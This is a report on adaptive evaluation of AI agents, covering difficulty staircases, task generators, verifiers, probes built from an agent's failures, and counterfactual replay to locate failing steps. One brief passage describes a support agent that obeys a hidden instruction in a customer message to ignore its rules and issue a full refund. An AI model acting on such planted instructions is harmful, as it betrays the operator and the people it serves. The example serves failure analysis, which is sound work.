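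Suppose an agent completes 90% of six-line claims, 70% of seven-line claims, 50% of eight-line claims and 30% of nine-line claims.

| Passes needed to step up | Success rate where the staircase settles | Length of claim for this agent | Average runs per step |
|---|---|---|---|
| One | 50% | Eight lines | 1 |
| Two in a row | 70.7% | About seven lines | 1.7 |
| Three in a row | 79.4% | Between six and seven lines | 2.4 |

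The agent's boundary therefore depends on the rule, so evaluators need to report both. The higher targets suit a developer who wants to know how much work the agent can do reliably, but they take more runs. If the Rasch model fits, evaluators can convert a boundary from one target to another, because the 70.7% and 79.4% levels lie 0.88 and 1.35 units of difficulty below the 50% level, respectively.

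A staircase also recovers from a lucky pass. The halving search in the invented sequence of ten runs is fast, but it never tests below a level the agent has passed, even by luck. After a lucky pass at twelve lines, a staircase would move up to thirteen, then back down once the agent failed. Examiners often begin with large steps to get near the boundary quickly, then switch to small ones. They can estimate the boundary by averaging the levels at which the staircase changed direction.

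### An early test that grew harder

AI researchers proposed raising difficulty with performance long before there were language-model agents. *Measuring universal intelligence* (Hernández-Orallo and Dowe, 2010) proposed an "anytime" test for machines, people and other animals, which an examiner could stop at any moment and which would give a more accurate result the longer it ran. *On the universality of cognitive tests* (Dowe and Hernández-Orallo, 2013) explains that the test begins with very simple artificial environments and makes them more complex and faster as the test-taker does well. The result reflects the complexity and speed the test-taker reaches, so the test does not run out of levels as a pool of tasks does.

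Its scale of difficulty came from mathematics and did not depend on anyone's past results. The Kolmogorov complexity of an environment is the length of the shortest program that can produce its description. It is low when the environment repeats a simple pattern and high when there are no regularities. No general procedure can compute this number exactly, so *Análisis de primeros prototipos de tests de inteligencia universales* (Insa Cabrera, 2011), a master's thesis on a prototype, approximated it with ordinary file compression.

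The prototype's environments had a few connected cells and two moving characters called Good and Evil, which followed a repeating pattern. The test-taker gained reward by sharing a cell with Good and lost reward by sharing one with Evil, so the best strategy was to predict where Good would go next. The description of one environment with eight cells took 119 characters and compressed to 60. Multiplying 60 by the nine moves in the pattern gives a complexity of 540.

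People took the same exercises as Q-learning, an algorithm that tries out actions and learns which one brings the most reward in each situation. People saw the cells on a screen, while the algorithm received them as a string of digits. The prototype left out the adaptive part of the proposal. Every test-taker went through the same seven environments, which had three to nine cells. They made 20 moves in the smallest environment and 80 in the largest.

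People did not clearly beat the algorithm, Q-learning. Insa Cabrera had helped it by trying 400 combinations of settings to tune it for such environments. Dowe and Hernández-Orallo suggest other explanations, including that the test did not adapt, the patterns were simple and the environments varied little. They conclude that the prototype did not measure intelligence properly. The results are little evidence about the adaptive test, because the experiment did not use it.

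In a separate experiment in the thesis, Insa Cabrera tested the difficulty scale by running a Q-learning agent for 10,000 moves in each of 300 environments. The agent's reward fell as complexity rose. Complexity hardly affected two programs that ignored the pattern, one that moved at random and one that followed Good whenever Good was within reach. The scale therefore captured difficulty only for the agent that had to learn the pattern.

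### Steps that depend on a score

A staircase changes the difficulty by the same amount after a narrow failure as after a complete one. *Agent-Testing Agent* (Komoravolu and Mrini, 2025) describes a system that makes larger changes after more extreme scores. It tests conversational agents, such as travel planners. The system reads the agent's code, questions the developer and searches published research to list suspected weaknesses. For each weakness, a language model invents a user with a request. A second model plays that user in conversation with the agent, and the first model scores the conversation from 1 to 10. The system runs three tests per weakness and sets the difficulty of each on a scale from 1 to 10.

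After a score s at difficulty d, the formula suggests a new difficulty

q = d + 3(2σ((s − 5.5)/2) − 1),

where σ is the same function as in the Rasch model and q cannot leave the range from 1 to 10. A score of 5.5 leaves the difficulty unchanged, and no single score can move it by more than three points.

Suppose an agent scores 9 at difficulty 5. Then σ(1.75) is 0.852, the step is 3 × 0.704, or 2.1, and the next test has difficulty 7.1. If the agent scores 4 there, σ(−0.75) is 0.321 and the step is −1.1, which suggests a difficulty of 6.0.

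The third test, however, has a difficulty of about 6.4, because the system averages the suggestions from all the tests so far. It weights each suggestion by e^(−|s − 5.5|/3), where s is the test's score, so scores near the middle count most. The score of 9 gives a weight of 0.31 and the score of 4 gives 0.61, so the average is (0.31 × 7.1 + 0.61 × 6.0)/(0.31 + 0.61), or about 6.4. Komoravolu and Mrini give extreme scores less weight because they consider them less reliable.

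Three tests are too few to find a strong agent's limit. The system starts at difficulty 5.5, so an agent with perfect scores receives tests at about 5.5, 7.9 and 9.0. The evaluation ends before the agent reaches the hardest level or fails a test.

Komoravolu and Mrini compared the system with ten professional annotators on a travel planner and an agent that writes Wikipedia-style articles. Each annotator tried each agent in the role of three users. The system finished in 20 to 30 minutes, while the annotators' round took ten days including scheduling. The system and the annotators both found problems with how the travel planner handled constraints and with the article writer's citations. Five annotators complained about the travel planner's tone and three about the article writer's, but the system reported no problem with tone in either.

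The system also tested the travel planner for five possible weaknesses that no annotator had mentioned. The planner handled four of them well, scoring 8.2 or higher on each. A more useful finding was that the article writer scored 3.5 for handling contradictory requirements, a weakness that no annotator had mentioned either.

These scores are hard to trust because the same model writes the tests, labels their difficulty and scores the results. If it misses a kind of error, it may not test for that error or lower the score when it occurs, and the inflated score then raises the difficulty. Komoravolu and Mrini argue that the scorer needs information about each test's purpose, which people have when they score tests they designed, but a separate scorer could be given the same information. They also did not check whether more agents fail tests labelled 8 than tests labelled 6.

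The paper's comparison with a reduced system shows how much the scores depend on the tests. Without the code analysis and the research search, the same article writer scored 8.5 instead of 4.3 for keeping track of context, and 1.7 instead of 6.0 for citations. The paper did not compare adaptive difficulty with fixed difficulty, so the experiment cannot show whether the update formula helps.

Lin, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *AdaT²*, measured the value of adapting, but their system adapts the kind of test, not its difficulty. It collects rules that an agent states in conversation, such as an airline's rule that all flights in a booking must have the same cabin class. It then pairs a rule with one of 91 instructions for changing a test, such as leaving out a required detail. It chooses the instruction based on which earlier pairs produced a test and whether the agent passed.

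To produce 50 tests, the system needed about 52 attempts for an airline agent and 53 for a retail agent, compared with about 75 and 70 when it chose pairs at random. With a ranking of the instructions that stayed fixed during the run, it needed about 55 and 52. Most of the saving therefore came from a good initial ranking. The fixed ranking's tests were valid less often in the airline domain, but the difference is uncertain because each method was run only three times.

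The system also favours instructions whose tests the agent passes, whereas an examiner looking for a failure would do the opposite. Lin and colleagues chose this because a failure can come from a faulty test or a mistaken judge. In a separate check, one of the paper's authors reviewed 15 failures on valid tests and confirmed a fault in the agent in 12. The reviewer had already seen the verdicts, which weakens the check, but an examiner could use the same kind of review before adjusting the difficulty after a failure.

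### What makes a task harder

All these rules work only if someone can produce a harder task on demand. If a program generates the tasks, the evaluator can make them harder by changing the program's settings. *Agentick* (Berseth, 2026) does this for 37 kinds of task on a grid, such as collecting coloured keys in the right order to open doors. Each kind has four levels, from easy to expert. Higher levels have larger grids, more objects, more complex constraints and longer runs. The program can make any number of new layouts at each level.

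Agentick has graded difficulty levels but does not adapt to the agent. Every agent receives the same 25 layouts of each task at each level, 3,700 runs in all, whatever its results. An examiner could run a staircase over the four levels, but the steps are coarse. If an agent passes at medium and fails at hard, its boundary is somewhere between them, and any of the four changes could have caused the failure.

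Rewriting a task can make it harder without adding any steps to the correct solution. *A Matter of TASTE* (Keren, Calderon and colleagues, 2026) applies this to τ²-Bench, in which an agent serves a customer played by a language model. The method, TASTE, first picks a sequence of tool calls and has a model write a clear task that requires it. A model then keeps the correct sequence the same but makes the customer vaguer or less cooperative and adds misleading records, such as a full flight on the route the customer wants.

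With Google's Gemini 3 Pro as the rewriter, these changes lowered the success rates of two agents by 36% to 55% in the airline and retail domains. With OpenAI's GPT-5.2 as the rewriter, the drop was 16% to 37%. Comparing the clear and rewritten versions isolates the effect of the rewriting, but a comparison with the original τ²-Bench also reflects the new tasks' different tool sequences. Success was 30% lower on the longer half of the new tasks than on the shorter half, and 43% lower on the half with a larger share of actions that change records.

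TASTE is not adaptive in this report's sense either. Its sampler learns from a language model's judgments of which tool sequences are plausible, not from the tested agent's results. The rewriting also produces only one harder version of each task, so a staircase would need further rewrites with a known order of difficulty.

A third way to get harder tasks is to have a stronger agent write them. In *SWE-Duel* (Minn, Sun and colleagues, 2026), coding agents write tasks for one another. One agent adds a feature to a real software project, hides a bug in it and writes tests that detect the bug. The other reviews the code without being told that there is a bug, and must repair it without breaking the feature or the rest of the project. Before accepting a task, the organisers give it to a fresh session of the agent that wrote it, which must find and repair the bug without seeing the tests that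 detect it. This guards against broken tasks, which any agent would fail, as does TASTE's check that an agent with partial hints can finish each task.

Minn and colleagues tested whether better models write harder tasks by having three successive versions of GLM write tasks for the same solver, DeepSeek V4 Pro. The solver failed one of 12 tasks by GLM-5.1, none of 13 by GLM-5.2 and six of 14 by GLM-5.3. Difficulty did not rise between the two older versions, but GLM-5.3 clearly wrote harder tasks than either. The samples are small, and the 95% interval for the solver's failure rate on GLM-5.3's tasks runs from 21% to 67%.

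A model's skill at solving tasks is also a poor guide to its skill at writing them. OpenAI's GPT-5.5, running in the scaffold Codex CLI, repaired 98.3% of the bugs it reviewed, but opponents failed the tasks it wrote only 13.1% of the time. They failed 27.3% of the time on tasks that Claude Opus 4.8 wrote with one scaffold and 7.3% of the time on tasks it wrote with another. An evaluator who wants harder tasks therefore has to test the author model and scaffold together instead of picking the best solver.

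The repair check also limits difficulty. An author cannot contribute a task that it fails to solve itself, so an agent better than every author may face no task beyond its ability. Adding new authors raises this limit but does not remove it. The tasks also do not adapt to the agent under test, because each author's tasks are stored before the matches begin and every opponent receives the same ones.

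### Several demands at once

A staircase on a single scale can mislead when several demands rise together. Suppose each level of an expense test adds lines to the claim, leaves more out of the instructions and requires more exact amounts. Two agents both start to fail at level three, one because it loses track of long claims and the other because it guesses when instructions are vague. Their results are the same, but they need different repairs. A single scale also cannot rank a long claim with clear instructions against a short claim with vague ones in a way that fits both agents, because the first agent finds the long claim harder and the second finds the vague instructions harder.

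An agent can fail at level three without having any one major weakness. If it handles each of the three demands 80% of the time, and the demands affect it independently, it passes 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8, or about 51%, of the tasks that combine them. A staircase that targets a 50% pass rate would settle near this level, and the evaluator might look for a single cause that does not exist.

Real agents differ in this way. In Keren and colleagues' comparison, with Gemini 3 Flash playing the customer, the agents built on Gemini 3 Flash and Claude Sonnet 4.6 both passed 72% of the original airline tasks. On the new tasks, Gemini 3 Flash passed 34% and Claude Sonnet 4.6 passed 64%, a gap that an ability score based on the easier original tasks would have missed. GPT-5.2 fell from 57% to 49%, overtaking Gemini 3 Flash. But when GPT-5.2 played the customer, Gemini 3 Flash stayed ahead on the new tasks, with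 56% to GPT-5.2's 34%, so the difficulty of a conversation depends partly on which model plays the customer.

Sometimes a setting that looks harder is easier. In Insa Cabrera's environments, the program that followed Good did relatively badly with only three cells, because it ran into Evil more often in a small space. A staircase that added cells after each success would have made the test easier for that program. Evaluators can check a scale before relying on it by running several different agents at widely separated levels and looking for any that do better at the higher level.

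A safer method is to raise one demand at a time while keeping the others easy. Wang and colleagues' system for desktop tasks grades seven demands separately for a similar reason. Testing length, vagueness and exactness in separate staircases of ten runs each would take 30 runs. Testing every combination of four levels of each would take 64, even with only one run per combination.

Separate staircases can still miss problems that arise only in combination. Vague instructions may do little harm on a short claim but a lot on a long one, where the agent has to remember its early guesses. A few tasks that are both long and vague can test for this. If an agent passes nearly all short, clear claims, 80% of long, clear ones, and 80% of short, vague ones, it should pass about 64% of long, vague claims if the two effects are independent. A much lower rate over enough runs would mean that length and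 vagueness make each other worse.

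## How are new tasks written from an agent's own failures?

Testing an agent on a few claims that are both long and vague can reveal that it handles that combination badly, but someone has to suspect the combination first. An examiner can look for such weaknesses by reading the results of the agent's own failed runs. It guesses at a weakness and writes a new task, or probe, to test the guess. A checker makes sure that the agent can complete the probe and that the verifier works. The agent then attempts the probe, and the examiner keeps, narrows or drops the guess before writing the next one.

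A probe is useful when rival guesses about a failure predict different results for it. In the invented expense test, two failed runs both missed the line below the edge of the screen, so the examiner guessed that the agent overlooks what is out of view. If so, the agent should also fail short claims on a screen small enough to hide a line, and pass long claims that fit on one screen. If length itself is the problem, the agent should pass those short claims and fail the long ones.

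A new failure is stronger evidence for a guess about an agent's weakness when the agent would be unlikely to fail without that weakness. Suppose the examiner thinks its guess has a 50% chance of being right, and expects the agent to fail 90% of the probes if it is. On a hard probe that the agent would fail 60% of the time even without the weakness, one failure raises the chance that the guess is right to 0.9/(0.9 + 0.6), or 60%. On a probe that the agent would otherwise fail only 10% of the time, one failure raises that chance to 90%. An examiner that only looks for hard tasks can therefore collect many failures and learn little about their cause.

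### Questions built from a model's reasoning

*Adaptively profiling models with task elicitation* uses this loop to test language models on law, forecasting, common misconceptions, politeness and harmful requests. The examiner starts with the model's marked answers and written reasoning on an ordinary set of questions. It is told to look for confusions in the reasoning, describe a suspected weakness and write a new question that exploits it. The system then groups the successful questions and summarises each group in a sentence. One finding is that OpenAI's o3-mini is prone to errors when a question repeats a false claim.

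As the examiner, GPT-4o wrote consistently harder legal questions when it could see the written reasoning than when it saw only which answers were right or wrong. The reasoning gave no such advantage for politeness ratings or multiple-choice questions about misconceptions, perhaps because those answers involve fewer steps that can go wrong.

A judge model compares each new question with existing ones and labels it sound, acceptable despite minor faults, or invalid. For multiple-choice questions, the examiner also multiplies a correctness score of 0 or 1 by a difficulty score from 0 to 5, so a hard question with a wrong answer key scores 0. Another filter removes questions too similar to earlier ones. People do little of the checking, and the paper mentions only a very small human evaluation of the judges. It also acknowledges that models have known biases as judges.

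One of the paper's examples has a doubtful answer key. In a profile of DeepSeek-V3, the examiner noted that the model had struggled to judge how accurate a company's statements must be before a merger can close. The examiner then wrote a contract clause that excuses errors too small to have a material adverse effect on the company. But according to the answer key, the statements must be accurate "without regard to any exceptions". A model that read the clause correctly could be marked wrong, and the examiner would count this as evidence for its guess.

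The forecasting questions need no answer key. The model gives the chance a of one event, the chance b of a second event if the first happens, and the chance c of both. By the rules of probability, ab must equal c. The paper measures the inconsistency as

|ab − c| / √(ab(a(1 − b) + b(1 − a)) + c(1 − c)),

with a small constant added under the root. If a model answers 50%, 60% and 50%, the product ab is 30% instead of 50%, and the score is about 0.32.

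The system started with 100 such sets of questions and gave the examiner the ten with the worst scores. The examiner proposed two hypotheses with five questions each, received the model's results and tried again until it had 30 questions with scores above 0.30. It then wrote roughly 30 similar questions. The model forecast each question five times, which reduced the effect of a single odd answer.

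The examiner affected the scores much more than the model under test did. GPT-4o's average inconsistency was 0.62 when DeepSeek-R1 wrote the questions and 0.33 when Llama-3.1-70B wrote them. With the same two examiners, Llama-3.1-70B's averages were 0.71 and 0.37.

This loop is better at finding failures than at testing explanations. If a round of questions does not expose a flaw, the examiner's instructions are to think of other hypotheses. The instructions also include suggested difficult topics, among them quantum computing and artificial general intelligence (AI that matches people across most kinds of work). One of the paper's main findings is that Claude 3.5 Sonnet exaggerates the connection between those two topics. The model may well do so, but the instructions had steered the examiner towards them.

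The system also keeps only the questions that the model gets wrong. If a model fails five questions that repeat a falsehood, the system keeps those five whether it asked six such questions or 50. To confirm the weakness, an evaluator would also need the questions the model got right and its results on similar questions that don't repeat the falsehood.

Testing the questions on other models provides part of the missing comparison. Weaker models generally failed questions written against strong ones, and the legal questions often caused failures in several models. The exception was forecasting, where questions aimed at o1-mini were easier than those aimed at much weaker models. The paper suggests that this is because o1-mini is a weak forecaster.

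A question that most models get wrong may be hard or faulty, and it reveals little about any one model. The paper therefore prioritizes patterns in which failures do not follow the models' general ranking. The repeated falsehoods rank high because they mislead o3-mini, a strong model, while a pattern that misleads only weaker models ranks low.

### Probes for desktop agents

Each new task for an agent needs a working environment and a verifier. CUA-SEE, Wang and colleagues' system for desktop tasks, supplies both for eight applications, including Chrome and the LibreOffice programs. It starts with 100 tasks from OSWorld, an established bank of desktop tasks, and develops them over four rounds. GPT-5.5 writes the new tasks and verifiers.

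In its shared mode, CUA-SEE uses the runs of three agents to sort tasks into those that all the agents find easy, those that all find hard, those that separate the agents, and those whose results are too unstable or confused to use. It then creates new tasks from these by raising one or more of a task's demands, adding a software function that no earlier task used, or both. Each new task keeps the central demand of the task it came from, so evaluators can follow 100 lines of descent from round to round. The system rejects any task that would need more than 85% of the 50 steps allowed.

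In the diagnostic mode, which probes one agent at a time, a planner reviews the agent's past runs and requests an experiment, such as a test of exact values at level 3 in the spreadsheet program. The writer model drafts that probe, along with an easier version that has fewer complications and, where possible, a harder or different version. It grades them on the following scales.

| Demand | Levels 0 and 1 | Levels 4 and 5 |
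|---|---|---|
| Scale consistency | One target, or two changed by a single bulk action | Seven or more targets |
| Precision control | No exact value, or a simple choice | Linked exact values, formulas or unit conversions |
| Target grounding (finding the right item) | A visible, clearly labelled item | A partly hidden item that the agent has to work out |
| State-dependent reasoning | At most one visible value to read | Decisions that depend on several values |
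| Procedure following | One or two obvious operations | A long chain in strict order, or an irreversible step |
| Feature integration | Controls in one part of the program | Linked objects in distant parts, or several applications |
| Verification and control | At most a basic check that the work is finished | Repeated correction without unwanted side effects |

A task's levels depend on its instructions, starting state and verifier, not on how agents perform. Level 4 on one of these scales is therefore more demanding than level 3 by definition, but a particular agent may do at least as well on it.

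The verifier scores each run from 0 to 1. A score of at least 0.99 is a pass and normally leads to a probe at a higher level. A score of 0.01 or less is a failure and leads to a probe at a lower level. Any score in between is partial and can have several causes, which the system tries to distinguish before it changes the level.

CUA-SEE excludes some runs when it estimates the boundary. If an agent scores zero after using all 50 steps, the run is labelled censored, because more steps might have changed the result. A run is confounded if something other than the intended demand could explain the result, such as a deeply hidden menu, a large amount of text to keep track of or a doubtful verifier. It is invalid if the setup failed or the verifier was missing. Excluding these runs avoids blaming the agent for a broken test. But it also excludes runs where the agent scores zero because it repeats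 the same clicks for 50 steps, which may be a real weakness.

One of Wang and colleagues' cases starts from a pivot-table task that Kimi-K2.6 attempts in LibreOffice Calc. A pivot table summarises rows of data, for instance as total sales by region. The following invented sequence shows how the rules would apply to such a task. Suppose Kimi builds a simple pivot table correctly, and the next probe also requires an exact number format. Kimi earns half the points, and it's unclear whether it chose the wrong columns or misunderstood the format. The next probe supplies a finished pivot table and asks only for the format. If Kimi fails again, formatting alone can cause a failure. If it passes, the examiner can test the choice of columns next.

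CUA-SEE separated demands in this way for other agents. After Gemini 3.5 Flash did well on a task in the image editor GIMP, the system used a probe to isolate whether it could set an exact opacity. Another probe, in Calc, separated Gemini's reasoning about a sheet's contents from its errors in transferring values. Kimi had mastered a text-replacement task in the code editor VS Code, and the system turned that task into a test of scale consistency.

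Wang and colleagues also combine the results into profiles. Gemini does well on exact values and on finding the right item, but has trouble staying consistent across many items. Seed 2.1 Pro is more sensitive to tasks with dragging and scrolling. These profiles are better treated as hypotheses than as conclusions, because the dragging score, for example, is the average score on whole tasks that require dragging. An agent that drags perfectly but then types the wrong number gets a low dragging score.

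The scores for neighbouring levels have a similar problem, because tasks at levels 3 and 4 can differ in application, function and origin. Wang and colleagues state that comparing them doesn't estimate the effect of raising a demand. The profiles also use one selected run per probe, so chance can produce an apparent boundary between two levels. The planner can order a repeat when results look odd, but a lucky pass that fits the expected pattern wouldn't look odd.

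### When the verifier changes with the task

A harder task usually needs a new verifier. If a task now requires an exact format as well as a correct total, a verifier that checks only the total would pass work in the wrong format. CUA-SEE breaks the new instructions into separate requirements and compares them with the old verifier's checks. It keeps a check if the requirement is unchanged, edits it if the required value has changed, deletes it if the requirement is gone, and adds a check for each new requirement.

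The new verifier must reject the starting state and accept a completed one. To test this, one model produces a completed state, and a second, without seeing how the first produced it, judges whether it satisfies the task. Both models then look for missing or trivial checks and wrong expected values. Across 962 diagnostic tasks, the verifiers averaged 4.82 checks and covered 92.5% of the requirements. If a verifier's checks are sound but cover only some of the requirements, CUA-SEE keeps it and records which requirements are missing.

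The averages below come from Wang and colleagues' results for the five agents in the shared mode.

| Round | Average score | Full passes | Average steps | Software operations covered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (OSWorld) | 77.6 | 77.6% | 19.5 | 127 |
| 1 | 60.6 | 35.8% | 27.4 | 235 |
| 2 | 59.7 | 31.8% | 32.7 | 311 |
| 3 | 54.0 | 23.0% | 37.4 | 391 |
| 4 | 47.5 | 16.4% | 39.3 | 464 |

Wang and colleagues highlight that the average score fell from 60.6 to 47.5 and steps rose from 27.4 to 39.3 between rounds 1 and 4. They also highlight a 3.65-fold increase in covered operations, but they measure it from round 0. Coverage roughly doubled between rounds 1 and 4.

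The starting round matters because the scoring changed after round 0. OSWorld's own verifiers gave every run in round 0 full marks or none, while new verifiers awarded partial credit from round 1. Partial credit raises the average score, but extra checks make a full pass harder, so nobody can tell how much of the change between rounds 0 and 1 comes from harder tasks.

The switch of verifiers also complicates one of Wang and colleagues' arguments that the tasks aren't tailored to particular agents. They point out that two agents whose runs did not shape the tasks, built on Qwen 3.7 Plus and GPT-5.5, lost 26.9 and 24.0 points, but those losses include the effect of the switch. From round 1 onwards, the two agents lost 13.4 and 12.0 points, close to the average loss of 13.4 points for the three agents whose runs shaped the tasks. That similarity supports the argument better than the larger losses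 do.

Part of the fall in scores after round 1 could come from the verifiers, since each new task also has new checks. Wang and colleagues reject this explanation partly because agents took more steps and used more text, neither of which depends on the verifier. These increases show that the tasks became longer, but longer tasks did not always lower scores much. Between rounds 1 and 2, the average run grew by about five steps while the average score fell by less than one point.

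Longer tasks also bring agents closer to the 50-step limit. Qwen 3.7 Plus averaged 47.1 steps in round 4, so many of its runs probably ran out of steps. An agent that works correctly but slowly loses points this way, and a higher limit might restore some of them.

Human judgments are the most direct evidence about the verifiers. People reviewed 400 of Kimi's runs and agreed with the verifier on 84.0% of them. Agreement rose from 81% to 89% over the four rounds. Some of that rise may be due to the growing number of failures, because two judges who both fail most runs will often agree by chance. If people and verifiers each passed 41% of runs at first and 19% later, the same as Kimi's full-pass rates on the shared tasks, chance agreement would rise from 52% to 69%. Cohen's kappa, which corrects for chance agreement, was 0.64 overall, where 1 is perfect agreement.

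Harder tasks probably explain most of the fall after round 1, because all five agents lost at least 11 points and nothing suggests that the verifiers became much stricter. But the paper has no ablation (an experiment that changes one component at a time) to measure how much the verifiers contributed. Evaluators could estimate this by having people grade runs from rounds 1 and 4 by one standard without knowing the round, or by comparing scores only on checks that stayed the same throughout.

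### Two policies that look alike

The third system, described in *AutoGym* (Noronha, Ravikumar and Lin, 2026), generates tasks for training and testing agents by starting with the solution. A language model first plans a valid route to the answer, then builds the data around that route and adds misleading records. The system works out the correct answer from the finished data and derives the verifier from it, so a valid task has a solution by design.

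In the main example, a manager asks whether a group of suppliers is meeting the required standard this quarter. The agent has to find 96 deliveries, calculate that 78 (81.25%) arrived on time, and compare this with the company's policy. Policy POL-027 requires 90% of deliveries to be on time. POL-089 covers the same goods but sets an 85% threshold for a different measure, the share of ordered goods supplied.

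In the example, agents apply the wrong policy (POL-089 instead of POL-027) and read only the first 50 deliveries because the rest are on a second page. AutoGym then produces more tasks with competing policies and more with results spread over several pages. This example illustrates the method and is not a measured result.

A probe for a suspected confusion also needs a detailed verifier. Since 81.25% is below both policies' thresholds, an agent that picks the wrong policy still concludes correctly that the suppliers are missing the standard. AutoGym's verifier therefore checks separately which threshold the agent used and whether it read past the first page, so the results can show which problem occurred even when one task tests for both.

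AutoGym adjusts the next round's demands by success rate, easing those that agents handle less than 30% of the time and strengthening those they handle more than 80% of the time. This suits training, because an agent learns little from a task it always fails. When the goal is diagnosis, however, it can lead the examiner away from the agent's most serious weakness.

New tasks can seem much easier once faulty ones have been repaired or discarded. Of 350 new office tasks in one set, 57% were hard for Claude Opus 4.6, meaning that its average score over eight runs was below 0.30. Noronha and colleagues then repaired faults in the data, answers and verifiers three times and discarded the tasks that were still faulty. Among the 280 that remained, which people also inspected, the share of hard tasks fell to 39% and the share of easy tasks rose from 30% to 51%. An examiner that had learned from the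 unchecked tasks would have treated many faults in its own tasks as weaknesses in the agent.

### Does another failure confirm the guess?

Suppose an agent fails more of the next round's purchasing tasks. The cause may be the competing policies, the extra pages or the additional work. To separate these causes, an examiner can write four versions of the same task: the original, one that replaces POL-089 with an unrelated policy, one that fits all 96 deliveries on one page, and one that makes both changes. Everything else stays the same, including the number of policies, the question and the correct answer. With eight runs of each version, invented results might look like this.

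| Similar policy present? | Pages of deliveries | Correct runs out of 8 |
|---|---|---|
| No | One | 8 |
| Yes | One | 3 |
| No | Two | 7 |
| Yes | Two | 2 |

The similar policy lowers the number of correct runs by five, whether there is one page or two. If it made no difference, a gap as large as 8 to 3 would appear in only about one in 40 such comparisons. Adding the second page lowers the number by one, with or without the similar policy, which could easily be chance. The examiner now has good evidence that this agent confuses the two policies, but little evidence that it stops reading too early.

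Testing the wider claim that the agent confuses similar rules in general requires new material. The examiner could repeat the comparison with two refund rules or two pay scales, writing all the pairs before it runs any of them. If it kept rewriting a pair until the agent failed, it would eventually find a failure even if the claim were false.

By this standard, the question-writing method in *Adaptively profiling models with task elicitation* mostly finds more failures. It produces several questions from one idea, but it discards correct answers and has no matched version without the suspected cause. CUA-SEE comes closer because it makes tasks easier as well as harder, limits rival explanations and tests parts of a failed task separately, but its small number of runs is a weakness. An evaluator could build the four versions directly with AutoGym, which controls misleading records separately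 from the rest of a task. However, AutoGym's own rule for the next round changes several features together.

Noronha and colleagues report measurements from only one test of tasks written from failures, and it has the same gap. They found that gpt-oss-120b, an open model from OpenAI, often made mistakes with dates, schedules and time zones, and they generated 92 usable tasks on those subjects. Of these, 59% were easy for gpt-oss-120b, compared with 89% for Claude Opus 4.6. No task was harder for Claude than for gpt-oss-120b, which the researchers take as a sign that the tasks target the suspected weakness.

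However, Claude is the stronger model in general, and the gap between the two was about as large on tasks that did not target dates. It was 29 percentage points on the easier set of office tasks (55% were easy for Claude and 26% for gpt-oss-120b) and 26 points on a set written by human experts, compared with 30 on the date tasks. The sets differ in other ways, so gpt-oss-120b may still have a weakness with dates. A better comparison would use the same scheduling tasks with the dates already worked out. If gpt-oss-120b nearly caught up with Claude on those, dates would be the likely cause of the gap on the original tasks.

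## Which step made the agent fail?

Matched tasks can show that an agent has trouble with dates in general, but a developer with one failed run also needs to know where that run went wrong. In the expense run from SaaS-Bench, the verifier detected the wrong date on the bill only at the end. The agent's earliest mistake was entering that date, some time before step 124. When it later tried to correct the date, it could probably still have saved the run by re-reading what it had entered.

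Even in a short run, the step that does the damage can come after the step that caused it. *Causal Agent Replay* (Shah, 2026) describes a support agent that receives a message with a hidden instruction to ignore its rules and issue a full refund. The agent looks up the order, decides to refund it, issues the refund and writes a polite confirmation. Issuing the refund does the damage, but the agent is only carrying out its earlier decision.

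Failure attribution is the search for the step that made an agent fail. An evaluator can read the trajectory and judge which step was responsible, or change a step and run the agent again. The second method is adaptive because the failed run determines where the next run starts.

### From failing inputs to failing runs

Delta debugging, a well-known method that Zeller and Hildebrandt described in 2002, finds what makes a program fail by cutting a failing input down to a minimal one that still fails. Suppose a program crashes on an eight-line file, but only when lines 3 and 7 are both present. The debugging tool tries each half of the file, and neither half crashes the program. It then tries removing smaller pieces. The program still crashes without lines 1 and 2, so the tool discards them, and later discards lines 5 and 6, then 4, then 8. Removing either remaining line prevents the crash,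 so the tool stops.

A tool that finds the cause of a failure by removing parts of the input relies on the program doing the same thing each time it receives the same file. Ordinary programs usually behave this way, but agents don't. Suppose an agent that normally fails a task still succeeds 10% of the time by luck. In 20 tests of versions that ought to fail, there is an 88% chance that at least one succeeds, and the tool may then keep a part of the input that has nothing to do with the failure.

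An evaluator can't simply delete a step from a trajectory, because the agent chose later steps in response to its result. If a tool deletes the step where the agent opened a form, for example, the later clicks on that form no longer make sense. The evaluator has to replace the step and let the agent choose every later step again.

### Changing one step

Counterfactual replay tests whether a suspected step caused the failure. The evaluator restores a checkpoint from just before that step, so that the agent and its applications are in the same state as in the failed run. The evaluator then changes only that step, for instance by making the agent open the invoice and read the date, and lets the same agent continue to the end. A single continuation could succeed by luck, so the evaluator runs several. The evaluator also runs several from the same checkpoint with the original step left in place,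 and compares the two success rates.

Suppose 13 of 20 runs (65%) succeed with the step changed, but only 2 of 20 (10%) succeed with it unchanged. If the step made no difference, a gap this large would appear less than once in 1,000 such comparisons. The size of the effect is less certain, with a 95% interval from about 25 to 73 percentage points.

Without the unchanged runs, the evaluator might credit the change with all 13 successes. If 12 of the 20 unchanged runs had also succeeded, those 13 successes would be almost no evidence that the change helped. The original failure would have been bad luck, and nearly any harmless change would have seemed to fix it. The recorded failure can't replace the unchanged runs, since it is a single run that the evaluator picked because it failed.

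Luan, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Repair or Resample?*, measured how unstable such outcomes are when several agents work together on web tasks. They repeated 54 successful runs three times each, with the model's randomness setting at zero. Of the 162 repeats, 85 failed, and 39 of the 54 tasks failed at least once. They also collected 536 failures and found that up to three fresh attempts at the task solved 6.9% of them. With the same number of attempts, having the system reflect on its failed answer solved 4.3%, and having a separate critic review the answer solved 3.7%. Without the comparison to fresh attempts, the successes of either feedback method could have looked like repairs.

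A run can succeed even when the original problem remains. One task asked how often it had snowed in Chicago on New Year's Eve from 2014 to 2023, and the system never found the weather records. In a plain rerun, the system answered 30% and acknowledged that it had relied on general historical patterns, but the verifier still accepted the answer.

The unchanged runs also have to start from the same step as the changed ones. *ReplayRCA* (Canale and Soulis, 2026) shows this with a 44-step task about refunds for late deliveries. Of five unchanged runs from each step, none succeeded from step 34, three from step 42 and one from step 43. One model proposed a different refund at step 42, and all five runs with that change failed. The change looks harmless compared with the unchanged runs from step 34, but it lowered the success rate by 60 percentage points compared with those from step 42. Across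 the paper's 62 failures, unchanged runs from a random step succeeded 27.7% of the time, even though Canale and Soulis had selected failures that nearly always recurred when the agent restarted before its first irreversible action. A later restart probably helps because it preserves correct work and leaves the agent fewer chances to make a mistake.

### When every later step changes too

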